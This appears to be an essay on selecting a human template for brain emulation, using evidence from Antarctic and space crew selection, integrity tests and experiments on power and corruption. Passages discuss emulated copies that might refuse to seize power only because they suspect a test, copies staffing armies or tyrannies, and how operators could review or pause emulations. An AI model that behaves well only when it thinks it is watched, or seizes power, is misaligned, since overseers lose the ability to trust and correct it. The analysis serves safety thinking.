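Suppose a programme has 1,000 people who have passed the existing screening, 50 of whom would develop a disorder, and a new test is right 80% of the time for both groups. The test would correctly flag 40 of the 50 and wrongly flag 190 of the other 950. The programme would reject 230 people, only 40 of whom would have developed a disorder. Of the 770 it accepted, ten would develop one, so the rate would fall from 5% to 1.3%.

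A programme could lose 190 suitable candidates and still fill its places only if it started with far more than it needed, as the Navy once did with its medics.

No test in these studies comes close to 80% accuracy. The next table shows what would happen if the programme rejected the same number of people using weaker tests. The middle rows assume that test scores correlate with an underlying tendency to cope, that both follow bell curves, and that the 5% who cope worst develop a disorder.

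| How the programme picks the 230 to reject | Rejected who would have become ill | Rejected who would have been fine | Rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| By lot | about 12 | about 218 | 5.0% |
| Test with a correlation of 0.15 | about 17 | about 213 | 4.3% |
| Test with a correlation of 0.29 | about 22 | about 208 | 3.6% |
| Test right 80% of the time | 40 | 190 | 1.3% |

A test with a correlation of 0.15 would prevent only five more cases than drawing lots. The argument over range restriction matters less than it might seem, because even with the corrected correlation, the test would miss more than half of the people who became ill.

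These figures describe large groups, but an emulation project might choose only one person to copy. If it made 770 copies of that person, they would probably have similar outcomes, rather than ten of them failing independently. There would be a small chance that nearly all the copies had trouble, and a large chance that hardly any did.

### The person or the station?

Palinkas and colleagues concluded that "few, if any" traits are useful predictors of performance in an Antarctic winter. They argue that the conditions matter more than a person's stable traits, and that coping methods that work at home may not work in Antarctica. Someone who deals with a bad day by going for a run or calling a friend can do neither at the South Pole in July. In the 1989 study, personality and coping correlated with depressive symptoms when the researchers measured them at the same time. But depressed people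 tend to describe themselves gloomily, which strengthens such a correlation even if personality has no effect on depression.

Over three winters at the South Pole, researchers asked each crew to sort its members' names into groups according to who spent time with whom. One crew had split into three cliques of five, which met in the biomedical area, the library and the bar, and six people belonged to none of them. In another crew, 16 people formed a single core, and 11 others were more loosely attached to it. The crew with cliques reported more tension, depression and anger throughout the winter than the crew with a core. The third crew had a mixed structure, and its reports fell in between.

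This comparison has a sample of only three, because it compares crews rather than individuals. The divided crew may have had a worse leader or a harder winter, or it may have split up because people were already unhappy. Research on leaders is weaker still, although Kanas's space station study linked supportive commanders to cohesive crews. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, says that American stations turned to personality tests after one person had a mental breakdown at one station and relations among the crew collapsed under poor leadership at another. Testing ordinary winter-overs would not have fixed the second problem.

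Physical surroundings do not predict behaviour much better than traits do. In the Navy data, a station's altitude, latitude and temperature had correlations of about 0.1 to 0.16 with mood symptoms, excluding sleep problems. The Navy's predictors left 83% to 91% of the variation unexplained. Some of that may come from the situation, such as crewmates and leaders, but some must come from unmeasured traits, news from home and raters' mistakes.

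Alfano and colleagues' study shows how difficult it is to separate the effects of screening from those of the station. South Pole staff were interviewed by a mental health professional before they went, while McMurdo staff had only medical screening. McMurdo staff were more anxious throughout and had more trouble with concentration, restlessness and sleepiness in the first two months. Alfano and colleagues suggest that the lack of psychological screening may explain the early trouble. But McMurdo also holds about five times as many people in winter, and they come and go more, whereas the South Pole crew arrives together. The study was also small, with 19 people at the Pole and 35 at McMurdo.

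People differ in lasting ways once they are isolated, as the Mars-500 crew did. Selection tests may have a poor record because the differences that matter in isolation are hard to see at home. Similarly, Sackett and colleagues found that in ordinary work, job-specific methods, such as trying out the work itself, tend to predict performance better than general measures of personality. Selectors might therefore learn more from a few weeks of realistic isolation than from another questionnaire, though no study has compared the two directly.

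### People who are better for it

Avoiding breakdowns is a narrow aim, because some people benefit from the winter. Of the 657 Navy winter-overs, 63% reported more symptoms, such as low mood, irritability and poor sleep, late in the winter than early on, but 28% reported fewer. Those who improved had less need to include others, to be included, or to show affection. Some of the improvement may be ordinary fluctuation, since a man who answered the first questionnaire in a bad week would probably look better on the second.

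Men at the harsher stations also had fewer mood symptoms. They slept worse early in the winter, but the difference was gone by the end. Palinkas and colleagues take this as a sign that people gain confidence from meeting a severe challenge. Alternatively, the harshest stations may have attracted tougher men.

The benefits may last. Palinkas compared the later hospital records of 328 enlisted Navy men who had wintered at small stations with those of 2,396 who had qualified but gone elsewhere. Over an average of about five years, the winter-overs had 20% fewer first admissions. They also had 36% fewer for mental disorders, but that difference was not statistically significant. *A Longitudinal Study of Disease Incidence Among Antarctic Winter-Over Personnel* reports no significant difference between the groups in the first year after the winter.

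The comparison is unusually good because both groups had volunteered and passed the same screening. But the Navy ranked the qualified volunteers within each trade rather than assigning them at random, so those who went may have been healthier to begin with. The winter-overs also had 73% fewer admissions for tumours, which is easier to explain by chance or an earlier difference between the groups than by a satisfying challenge. The study is better evidence that wintering did these men no lasting harm than that it improved their health.

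Winter-overs' own accounts are more favourable. Australians surveyed reported far more positive experiences than negative ones, according to USC Dworak-Peck, the social work school where Palinkas later taught. Many people felt a strong sense of accomplishment and volunteered to go back.

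## What would an emulated mind have to withstand?

An emulation might have to withstand an hour of work or a stretch of thinking longer than recorded history, depending on what its makers want it for. Few people who write about emulations discuss isolation directly, so we have to infer the conditions from what they say about speed, copying and work.

### Fast workers in crowded cities

The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed picture of life as an emulation, or "em", in *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). He assumes that ems become cheap enough to take most human jobs, and uses economics and other established sciences to work out how they would live. In his scenario, a typical em runs 1,000 times faster than a human. It works perhaps 12 hours of its own day in a pleasant virtual office, for wages close to the cost of its hardware, and never has to feel hunger, pain or illness.

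In Hanson's scenario, short-lived copies do most of the work. An em copies itself at the start of a working day, and the copy retires or ends when the day is over. Many of these copies' tasks take about an hour. Hanson expects ems to regard such an ending as something they chose not to remember rather than as a death. Other ems live much longer, often in teams whose members start together, finish together and mostly socialise with one another. After a few centuries of subjective experience, an em becomes too inflexible to compete with younger ones and has to retire. Retirement is very cheap if the em runs at a slow speed.

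These ems live in dense cities among huge numbers of others running at similar speeds, so they are not isolated in the way a polar crew is. Only the humans are out of reach. The first few emulations would be much lonelier, since hardly anyone else would be running at their speed. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to be of people at the peak of their careers, many of whom would presumably leave families behind.

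In an interview with Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson said that most ems would descend from the few hundred humans who proved most productive as ems. They would keep roughly the human range of desires, including ones that no longer served any purpose. In his book, he adds that competition would favour people who are smart, gritty, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and calm. The Navy's successful winter-overs were also calm, but they scored low on extraversion and conscientiousness. Hanson's list is based on what makes people productive, so it may suit a city full of ems better than a few isolated ones.

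Bryan Caplan, another economist, thought Hanson had drawn the wrong conclusion from such severe selection. In Econlib (2016), he asked why employers would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Such people might find emulation easier to bear, but they would be a poor choice for any job that requires telling the operators they are wrong. The last Skylab crew, for example, was right to complain about its timetable.

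### Copies that agree to end

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, starts from similar economics and argues that groups of related copies would outcompete other emulations if their members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group could save one member's state when it is most rested and alert, run a copy on a task lasting less than an hour, delete the copy, and start the next task with a fresh one. Shulman thinks this could make emulations several times more productive at short tasks.

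The same method could produce emulations with known loyalties. All copies of a saved state begin with the same motives, so testers could inspect the software of some copies while putting them through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations. The results would also apply to the other copies, at least at first. Experience might then change a copy's values, so each would consent to deletion after a limited time, before its values had changed much.

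No space agency can do anything like this. NASA cannot send a finalist to Mars, see how the trip goes, and then offer the job to the same finalist, unchanged by the trip. But staged situations have a weakness, because a copy that turns down an offer to seize power may do so because it suspects a test. Hanson treats this kind of suspicion as an advantage. His ems agree to spend some time in simulations they cannot tell from reality, so they suspect a simulation whenever something unusual happens and are especially loyal at those moments.

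Shulman assumes that some templates would accept deletion, and gives two reasons why they might. Some people believe continuity of memories and personality is what matters in survival, and a copy saved last night preserves nearly all of that. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teleporter that destroys the body and builds a duplicate elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person would die. Others might not expect to survive but still accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier may accept death, particularly if another copy could continue their projects.

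But people risk nothing by holding a view about teleporters, and nobody knows whether those who are relaxed about deletion in a survey would stay relaxed an hour before it happened to them. The survey also asked about one duplicate replacing one person, not about copies who exist side by side, as Shulman points out.

Some copies would fare worse than the workers. Shulman describes testing teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies and keeping only the best performers. Researchers could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. He expects that most emulations altered this way would end up impaired or mentally ill. A template for this work would need to accept that copies would be deleted and that many would probably become mentally ill first.

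### A person with all the time they need

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined the most complete isolation of the three. He tried to specify a goal for a powerful AI by describing a process for working out the right values instead of stating those values directly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this approach "indirect normativity."

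In Christiano's version, an emulation of a particular human deliberates in a hypothetical environment, with powerful resources and an extremely long time to think. The AI's goal is to pursue whatever values that person eventually settles on. The AI would only need to reason about how the deliberation would end, without running all of it, much as a chess player can see that a position is lost without playing on to checkmate.

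Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. In later work he preferred to rely on the judgement of people in the real world, partly because people in such strange hypothetical circumstances might reach bad conclusions.

This template would need to stay sane, keep caring about getting the answer right, and resist using the opportunity to benefit themselves, but they need not be productive or willing to die. With enough resources, they might simulate companions and advisers, but they would have to decide which ones to trust. No one outside could correct them, because the AI would treat their conclusion as right by definition. Long before they reached a conclusion, their situation would be far beyond anything we can learn about from a winter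 at the South Pole.

### Emulations as safety researchers

Several proposals would use emulations to make AI safer. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon describes emulation as an unstable stage in technological development that might still help people build safe AI. The participants in the dialogue about an uploading "moonshot" similarly hoped to run emulated safety researchers at high speed. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues listed another motive for brain emulation: AI systems built like human brains might be easier to align with human values. They leave ethical and social questions aside, so they do not describe how such a mind would live.

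An emulated safety researcher would probably have a lonelier working life than Hanson's short-lived copies. A copy that exists for an hour can check a calculation but can hardly develop a new theory, which may take years and many abandoned drafts. The researcher would also run experiments on computers no faster than anyone else's. If training a test model took a day, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a wait of about 2.7 years.

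### The arithmetic of a thousandfold speed-up

Hanson's typical speed makes a useful example because the sums are easy.

| Time outside | Time for the emulation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | Almost the longest round trip for a message to Mars, about 44 minutes |
| 43 seconds | 12 hours | One of Hanson's working days |
| 1 minute | 16.7 hours | – |
| 20 minutes | 2 weeks | The break in contact in CHAPEA |
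| 8.8 hours | 1 year | – |
| 12.5 hours | 520 days | Mars-500 |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | – |
| 1 week | 19 years | The gap between an astronaut's family video calls |

To an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human brain, a person who answered within a fifth of a second would seem to pause for more than three minutes. A sentence that took ten seconds to say would last nearly three hours, so people outside would have to write instead. If someone took a minute to read a question and type a reply, the emulation could finish a day's work and sleep before the reply arrived.

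Psychological support on NASA's model would be impossible at this speed. Astronauts talk with a psychologist every two weeks, but two weeks of the emulation's life would pass in 20 minutes of outside time, about the length of one talk. A human psychologist would have to begin a new session almost as soon as the last one ended, and each session would take up more than ten days of the emulation's life.

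Over longer periods, the emulation would also grow apart from the people it knew. It could live 50 years in 18 days. A daughter who was six at the time of the scan would still be six, but the emulation would be trying to remember her after 50 years.

### Companions and pauses

Running faster than humans doesn't have to make an emulation lonely. Other emulations running at the same speed could talk to it normally, and one of them could do the psychologist's job. Its life would then be more like life at a polar station, with the same risk of quarrels, cliques and bad leaders.

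The companions would have to be close by. Hanson estimates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their hardware is within 15 kilometres, because over longer distances the signal delay would exceed their reaction times. A message sent from London to New York by optical fibre takes at least a twentieth of a second to get a reply, which an emulation at this speed would experience as nearly a minute. If two projects on different continents each ran one such emulation, the emulations could exchange messages but could not chat in real time.

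The companions might also be copies of the same person. Hanson expects such copies to trust each other more than identical twins do, but also to avoid arguing or competing with each other, and to keep to one copy per social setting so that relations stay simple. Nobody has ever lived with a copy of themselves, so we don't know whether sharing the same habits would help copies understand each other or make them find each other intolerable.

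An emulation could slow down to human speed to talk to humans. An hour's call with family would then last an hour for both sides, but colleagues still running 1,000 times faster would be without the caller for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A team could avoid this by slowing down together.

Pausing would help even more with waiting. A paused emulation has no experiences, so if its operators paused it after each question it asked until they had a reply, the reply would seem to come immediately. They could also pause it while they reviewed its state, but that would lose much of the speed-up. If an emulation ran through a week of its own time in ten minutes, a ten-minute review after each week would halve its overall speed.

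| Length of each review | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 1 hour | About 144 |
| 1 day | About 7 |

A project that examined its emulation as carefully as this would give up most of the advantage that made emulation attractive. If it were racing another project, it would be under pressure to review less often or to let other emulations do the reviewing.

### Which conditions people have already faced

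The next table compares the conditions astronauts and winter-overs face with those emulations might face. There is a long record of humans living under some of these conditions, and no record for others.

| Condition | Astronauts, simulated crews and winter-overs | Emulations | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Days to about 17 months | An hour, decades, or far longer | From crews, up to about 17 months |
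| Company | From a single companion to a few hundred people | None, a team, or copies of oneself | Plenty for groups; none for copies |
| Body and senses | Intact, in cramped or bleak surroundings | Simulated, and perhaps incomplete | None for a simulated body |
| Danger | Fire, cold, loss of air | Deletion, theft, tampering, software faults | For physical danger only |
| Contact | Calls and messages, sometimes delayed | Waits of hours or years unless someone pauses or slows the emulation | For delays of up to 22 minutes each way and two weeks of silence |
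| Prospect of return | A date and a way home | Retirement at human speed, or nothing | None from crews without an end date |
| Copying | – | Possibly millions of copies | None |
| Resetting | – | Return to any saved state | None |
| Power over others | Very little | Possibly enormous | From rulers and officials, not isolated crews |

We know slightly more about long confinement than the table suggests. Some prisoners have spent decades in confinement, and enclosed monks and nuns commit themselves to it for life. But prisoners do not volunteer, and monks and nuns share a faith and a centuries-old daily routine, so we can't infer much from either group about a researcher alone in a virtual office. There is also no precedent for a person living 300 years, as an emulated mind might.

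Short-lived copies avoid the problem of duration. A copy that starts each morning from the same saved state never reaches its second month of confinement, so it cannot develop the slowly worsening insomnia that one Mars-500 crew member had. But it also cannot remember the previous day, so a task that takes months needs a copy that lives through those months.

The prospect of return could be better for an emulation than for an astronaut. Suppose a project promised an emulation retirement at human speed after five years of work. Those five years would take less than two days outside, so the emulation's children would have hardly aged when it returned. But its family might not accept it as the person they knew, especially if the scan had killed that person. The promise would also mean little if the operators could afford to run only the emulations that were still working.

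The physical and sensory strains on an emulated mind would depend largely on engineering that does not exist yet. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether a faithful emulation needs a model of the whole body or only of the brain. The model would need some way to receive sensory information and signals such as hormones. Current models mostly leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole groups of neurons respond and affects mood and alertness. An early emulation might therefore feel wrong in ways it could not describe, and its operators might mistake a fault in the model for a reaction to isolation. Hanson assumes that these problems have been solved by the time he describes, when ems relax in beautiful virtual worlds.

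Virtual surroundings can prevent direct violence, which is a danger within polar crews. An em at a virtual SANAE IV could shout at the team leader but not hit him. Hanson's ems instead fear that copies of them will be stolen, and astronauts have no comparable fear. A thief could torture the copy, enslave it or extract its secrets, and the original might never find out.

The largest difference between astronauts and emulated minds is how much power they could hold. The most harm Wally Schirra could do on Apollo 7 was to annoy mission control and risk damaging the three astronauts' eardrums. Shulman describes copies of a single saved state staffing a whole army, bureaucracy and police force, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents. He notes that such a force could uphold a liberal democracy or create a permanent tyranny. Christiano's template would settle the aims of an AI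 that might be more powerful than any government. Most of what we know about how people behave with great power comes from people who had rivals, ageing bodies and subordinates who could refuse an order.

### Would the template's values survive?

Passing a test of character in ordinary life may not tell us much about how a mind would behave in the conditions an emulation would face. Machine-learning systems often fail when their inputs differ from those in their training. A program that has learned to recognise cows in fields, for example, may not recognise one on a beach. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, saw no reason to think that human values are immune to this problem. Dai argued that even well-meaning AIs might give people so much power, or put them in such new situations, that their moral development could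 not keep up. The wiki entry *Human safety problem* quotes a passage that compares a human to a badly designed AI that is "safe" only because it has passed tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

Voting is a good example. Suppose the template believed all their life that each person should have one vote, and risked prison for it. Then a candidate makes a million copies of a supporter the night before an election. The template's old conviction does not settle whether each copy should get a vote, including those that will end by the evening. Hanson thinks that one vote per emulation would work badly and that weighting votes by how fast each emulation runs might be feasible, though most campaigners for universal suffrage would have thought such weighting a terrible idea. What replaces the old conviction may depend on who talks to the emulation first.

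As a remedy, Dai suggested that an idealised human could be safer than an actual one, such as an emulation living in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, with other people for company and protection from manipulation. Its surroundings would stay close to those in which its values had formed. This is an argument for making an emulation's life as unlike an isolation chamber as possible. Some conditions would still be unfamiliar, such as deciding what happens to everyone outside the environment, or having lived there for 400 years.

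Some AI safety researchers reply that nobody has to solve this problem in advance. If AI keeps people safe and their options open, they can take as long as they like to work out what they want, using better tools as these become available. This seems right for humanity as a whole, where critics, rivals and new generations can notice when a group has gone wrong. It is less convincing for one fast emulation, because the mind that may have made the mistake is also the one that has to correct it.

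A more cautious approach would build up from short periods. If an hour of reading in a controlled room almost never corrupts someone's values, a project could start with such hours and have other copies check the result of each one before going further. But even a small risk adds up over many steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of doing lasting harm that the checkers missed, the chance of at least one such failure in 100 steps would be 63%. The checkers would have to be much more reliable, and copies of the same person might all miss the same thing.

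Hanson gives a reason to doubt that all such change is a failure. He thinks much of the difference between people's behaviour and their ancestors' comes from adapting to new circumstances, and that people overrate the role of moral progress. He expects ems to adapt too, towards older values such as honour, hierarchy and hard work, and asks readers to try to see the ems' world as its residents would before disowning them. By that standard, an emulation that came to reject its template's politics might just have adapted. But a project that had picked the template for those politics would have lost the trait it picked. The emulation's assurance that it now saw more clearly would be weak evidence, because people who have changed for the worse often think the same.

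### Consent and welfare

All of this matters for the emulation's own sake if it can suffer. Anders Sandberg argues that researchers who are unsure should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. For an emulation of a human, this would presumably mean following the rules for experiments on people, including informed consent and the right to withdraw.

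A template could consent before the scan, and the emulation would remember consenting. But someone who agrees to a thousandfold speed-up cannot know what the third subjective decade will be like. Their consent also covers people who do not exist yet, since each copy will have experiences that the template never had and may not want to continue.

Consent becomes even stranger if an emulation has more than one template. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary company that builds an emulation called Emma from brain scans of thousands of high-functioning, eager volunteers. Many of her initial settings are averages across their brains. At first her thinking is so disordered that she can hardly be said to have beliefs or desires, but as her brain comes to resemble a normal one, experts find it harder to doubt that she is conscious. She then becomes intelligent enough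 to trigger a series of safety requirements, and the company has to ask whether its measures to protect other people from her are fair to her.

None of the volunteers who agreed to be scanned also agreed to be Emma, the average of them all. Careful selection would not solve this, because the average of thousands of well-adjusted people may not be well adjusted. She would also spend the first part of her existence in a state we would treat as a medical emergency in anyone else.

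Researchers may be slow to notice when such questions begin to apply. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* cites a 2024 study that simulated the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease and remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on human subjects, have no limits. That view is reasonable for a simple model of a diseased network, but the same laboratory habits would be alarming if the model were detailed enough to be a person.

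The right to withdraw would have to work at the emulation's own speed. Hanson expects emulations usually to have a right to suicide, but that right would be close to worthless if it depended on a human reading a request. If an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human asked to stop on Friday evening, and its operators read the message 63 hours later on Monday morning, it would have waited more than seven years. It would need a control it could use itself, preferably one that paused it instead of deleting it, so that a decision made on a very bad day would not have to be final.

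## Which selection practices would carry over to choosing a template?

A practice is worth borrowing if it worked for crews and the reason it worked would also apply to emulations. Weekly family calls probably help astronauts, but they would do little for an emulation running so fast that it lived through 19 years between calls.

The table applies both tests to eight practices. The middle column is based on evidence from crews, but the last is inference because nobody has chosen a template yet.

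| Practice | Did it work for crews? | Would it work for emulations? |
|---|---|---|
| Select-out screening | Probably, for recent severe illness | Yes, for disorders of the brain |
| Job analysis | It gave agencies better criteria, based on expert opinion | The method would, but there are no experts yet |
| Select-in traits | Weakly, and the best traits vary with the job | Little reason to expect it |
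| Observed isolation | Promising, but nobody has compared it with interviews | Yes, for strains that a trial can reproduce |
| Peer ratings | Colleagues agree with one another; it is less clear that they predict anything | Yes, from people who knew the template; doubtful between copies |
| Crew composition | Plausible, from small studies | Partly, since nobody has studied copies |
| Continuing support | Probably, though nobody has separated it from selection | Only at the emulation's own speed |
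| Early return | Yes, where there is transport | Yes, as a pause, if someone acts in time |

### Screening, job analysis and traits

Much of the medical screening for crews would not carry over because it concerns the body. A bad tooth matters at the South Pole, and a Soyuz capsule takes only people within a certain range of weights. Brain disorders would matter more than they do in a crew because every copy would inherit them, and they might also be harder to treat. If a template's bipolar disorder had responded well to lithium, treating the emulation the same way would require a model detailed enough to reproduce lithium's effects.

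An emulation project would have good reason to exclude people with recent psychosis or early dementia. A much longer list of exclusions would also rule out people who would have been fine and give others a reason to hide their histories, as strict rules do in Antarctica.

Job analysis carries over as a method, but its results do not. In NASA's latest analysis of year-long missions, small group living ranked sixth for the space station but second for a smaller vehicle with delayed communication, according to *When people start getting real*. If the ranking can change that much between two missions of the same length, a copy that checks calculations for an hour and a researcher who thinks for decades would need separate lists.

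Group living could also require different skills of an emulation. In a virtual office, mess could vanish on command, so tidiness would hardly matter, but a colleague's annoying jokes would be as much of a problem as before. The first list of criteria for an emulation would be a guess, and the project would have to revise it after interviewing the first emulations.

Select-in traits have the weakest case for carrying over. *Human behavior and performance in deep space exploration*, a review of open research questions, describes the data on individual differences as "relatively limited in a predictive sense". Even calmness, which has the best record, predicts only a little, and a project that relied on such traits would be applying those predictions to a new kind of life.

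### Watching people under strain

A long isolation trial should reveal more than an interview because few people can keep up a good impression for months. Mars-500 suggests that even a month or two could be informative.

The trial would have to resemble the job, unlike the Soviet isolation chamber, which tested how candidates handled solitude and did not reveal Grigori Nelyubov's indiscipline. We can infer that a good trial for a template would involve several months with a few colleagues, dull work, late replies, and supervisors who are sometimes wrong. The supervisors' mistakes would show whether a candidate corrects a mistaken instruction, obeys it, or quietly ignores it. No trial on a living person could reproduce having no body or meeting a copy of oneself.

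A project could save time by recruiting people who have already spent a winter at a polar station, because dozens of colleagues have watched each of them for most of a year. But few such people would have the skills for, say, AI safety research.

Those colleagues' opinions would be valuable, though evidence that peer ratings predict performance is limited. *When people start getting real* covers 83 people in 24 crews, on missions of 45 to 240 days. Crews with better group living skills were more cohesive and more willing to serve together again. After the researchers allowed for the day and type of mission, these skills explained a further 40% of the variation in that willingness, but only 8% in team performance. The crews supplied all these ratings themselves, so a crew in a good mood might have scored everything highly.

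Astronauts on the space station do not traditionally rate one another, which makes some sense, because people who depend on each other may not want to put their complaints on record. If emulations rated one another, a low rating might lead the operators to delete a colleague, so friends would have a strong reason to inflate their scores and rivals to lower them. Copies of one person might also overlook the same faults. Former crewmates and flatmates would have less at stake in rating the template.

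### A team of copies

*Team Composition Issues for Future Space Exploration* (Bell, Brown and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 28 studies of how a crew's make-up affects life in isolation and similar settings. Most of the studies were small, and only a few involved more than a year of confinement. In general, people got on better with others who shared their values. In a 105-day simulation, subgroups formed around attitudes to pleasure, kindness and tradition, and tension rose over time, possibly because the crew was gaining autonomy.

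Sharing a need to dominate seems to have the opposite effect. In one experiment, pairs of dominant people became more territorial during isolation, while pairs with one dominant member became less territorial. In another, mixed pairs reported less stress than pairs in which both people were dominant or neither was. But in one simulation, a commander reduced competition by allying with another dominant man.

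Copies of one person would, at first, match on both values and dominance. Two copies of someone who likes to be in charge might compete from the start, while two copies of someone who avoids it might each leave every decision to the other. This is an inference from pairs of strangers, but it favours a template who is comfortable both leading and following.

Hanson expects that employers will usually copy whole teams. A project could look for one mixed team that works well and run it many times, which no space agency can do. But it would have to be careful when replacing individual members. Bell and colleagues describe a "host-guest problem" on Russian missions, where tension rose and work fell behind when visitors joined an established crew. If operators restored one member of a team to a state saved two years earlier, that person would be in a similar position to a visitor, with no memory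 of the two years the others had since worked together.

### Support and a way out

The Institute of Medicine's *Safe Passage* (2001), a report on astronaut health, argues that the organisation of work and living conditions must be a primary consideration in planning long missions. The last Skylab crew, for example, needed a better timetable, and choosing different men would not have fixed it. We can infer that an emulation project should put as much effort into the emulation's working life as into choosing the template. If the project used a second emulation as a psychologist, it would have to choose a template for that one too.

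Early return would work better for emulations than for astronauts in one respect, because operators could pause one emulation and leave its colleagues running, whereas astronauts who share a capsule have to leave together. But somebody would have to notice that the emulation was in trouble and be willing to go without its work. A project could let an emulation pause itself, and could also agree in advance on signs of distress that would trigger an automatic pause.

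Restoring an earlier state would undo the harm as well as stop it, but it would also erase whatever the emulation had learned, including its reasons for complaining. Suppose NASA could have restored the Skylab crew to their first morning whenever they objected to the timetable. The crew would have fallen behind and objected again every time, and the planners might never have realised that the timetable was at fault.

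### What the two jobs have in common

Crew selection practices could carry over because an emulation's operators would want much the same person as those who select crews. They would need someone who tolerates monotony, reports mistakes honestly and cooperates with supervisors despite long delays in communication, even if they are not physically distant. If an emulation carelessly contaminated an experiment, the operators might never find out unless it told them. Antarctic stations and space agencies depend on this kind of honesty too, and few ordinary jobs test all three qualities at once for months.

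Even if crew selection predicts poorly, it might still be the best guide available, because no other precedent is obviously better. A distinguished academic career, for example, reveals little about how someone would live with five colleagues and no visitors.

This argument is fairly strong for an emulation whose life resembles a crew's. A small team of emulations that runs for a subjective year at a modest speed-up, with regular contact and no control over anything important, would face many of the same conditions as a crew. The argument weakens as the job becomes less like this, and it is weakest for an emulation with a great deal of power.

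### Crews have never had much power

Space agencies choose people to do a job and come home. Astronauts remain subject to the law while they are away, and most want to keep their careers. Space stations and polar bases also contain little worth seizing. A peaceful winter therefore shows how people behave when they have much to lose from misconduct and little to gain. More peaceful winters would not show how the same people would behave if they commanded an army of their own copies.

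A crew's good record is therefore mostly evidence that its members cope well, but a project that gave emulations power would need evidence of integrity. Psychologists have studied integrity separately, and it does not seem to correlate with coping.

Employers have long used integrity tests to identify applicants who may steal or break rules. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) describes two kinds: some ask openly about attitudes to dishonesty, while others infer integrity from traits such as dependability. It combined 665 correlations and concluded that the tests predict both job performance and misconduct across many settings. They predicted disruptive behaviour in general, such as absence, rule-breaking and violence, better than theft alone.

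*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012), a later analysis of 104 studies, was less favourable. It estimated a correlation of 0.32 with misconduct at work, but the figure depended heavily on how researchers had measured the misconduct.

| Source of information about misconduct | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|
| The employees themselves | 0.42 |
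| Employers' records | 0.15 |
| Other people | 0.11 |

Someone frank enough to admit stealing on the test would probably admit it again on a second questionnaire, which would raise the first figure. Records and colleagues miss misconduct that nobody noticed, which would lower the other two, so the true value may lie in between. In *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012), Ones and her colleagues objected that the new analysis by Van Iddekinge's team used only part of the available data, but the team stood by its results. Both sides studied employees who could be fired if caught, which limits what either estimate can show about a mind that nobody could fire.

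### Honesty when nobody is looking

Some experiments let people cheat without any risk of exposure. A participant rolls a die in private and wins a few euros by reporting the right number. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but the proportion of liars in the group follows from the known chance of winning. If a fraction d of people would lie and the chance of an honest win is p, the proportion who report a win is

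d + (1 − d)p

If p is 25% and 45% of people report a win, d is about 27%.

Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, combined 16 such studies, with 5,002 responses. The best predictor of cheating was Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. Among people one standard deviation below average on this trait, 38% were willing to cheat, compared with 15% of those one standard deviation above average. The link was no weaker when people had answered the personality questionnaire at least two weeks before the game. Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2025), in *Filling in the missing pieces*, confirmed the link in 1,916 people, using two behavioural measures of dishonesty.

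Emotionality, a trait that includes anxiety, made no difference to cheating. People who scored higher on a separate measure of neuroticism seemed to cheat slightly more, but the result was inconclusive. So a programme that chose the calmest applicants would probably get people who coped a little better and cheated about as often as everyone else. In some people, calmness and indifference to others may have the same cause.

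An emulation project could add a measure of Honesty-Humility to the tests that crews take. But the participants in these studies had no reason to fake their answers, while someone who wanted to become a powerful emulation would have a strong reason to appear modest. The participants could also gain only about five euros by cheating, and resisting a small temptation may not predict much about resisting a large one.

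### What power did to honest people

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested what happens when people gain power they did not seek. They ran games with real money among students at a Swiss business school. Before anyone knew who would lead, everyone said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% approved of the selfish option, which cost the group more than the leader gained. The researchers then appointed 168 leaders and gave extra power to 72 of them, chosen at random.

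At first, every leader had one follower. The fair-minded default paid the leader 100 points and the follower 70, and the selfish option paid the leader 150 and the follower 10. After five rounds, the leaders with extra power each received two more followers. After another five rounds, they also got an option that paid the leader 250 points and each of the three followers 10. A hundred points were worth about two dollars.

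Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those with little power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power. People with higher honesty scores made fewer selfish choices at the start, but power affected them too.

The powerful leaders also faced a bigger temptation. According to the researchers' model, these leaders' chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when they gained more followers, and then to 39% when the 250-point option appeared. Most of the rise came with the larger prize, so the experiment cannot show that power alone changed anyone's character. That hardly matters for choosing a template, because real power would bring both more followers and larger prizes.

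The game also shows the weakness of interviews. Nearly everyone could state what a responsible leader should do, so an interviewer would have learned almost nothing by asking. People who have worked under a candidate who was not closely supervised might be a better source. Among crews, the leader of a winter station comes closest to that position, with authority over about 20 people for months. If a project recruited a station leader, the opinion of someone who worked under them, such as the cook, might be more informative than their score for coping. This is an inference, and a station leader still has far less power than some emulations might.

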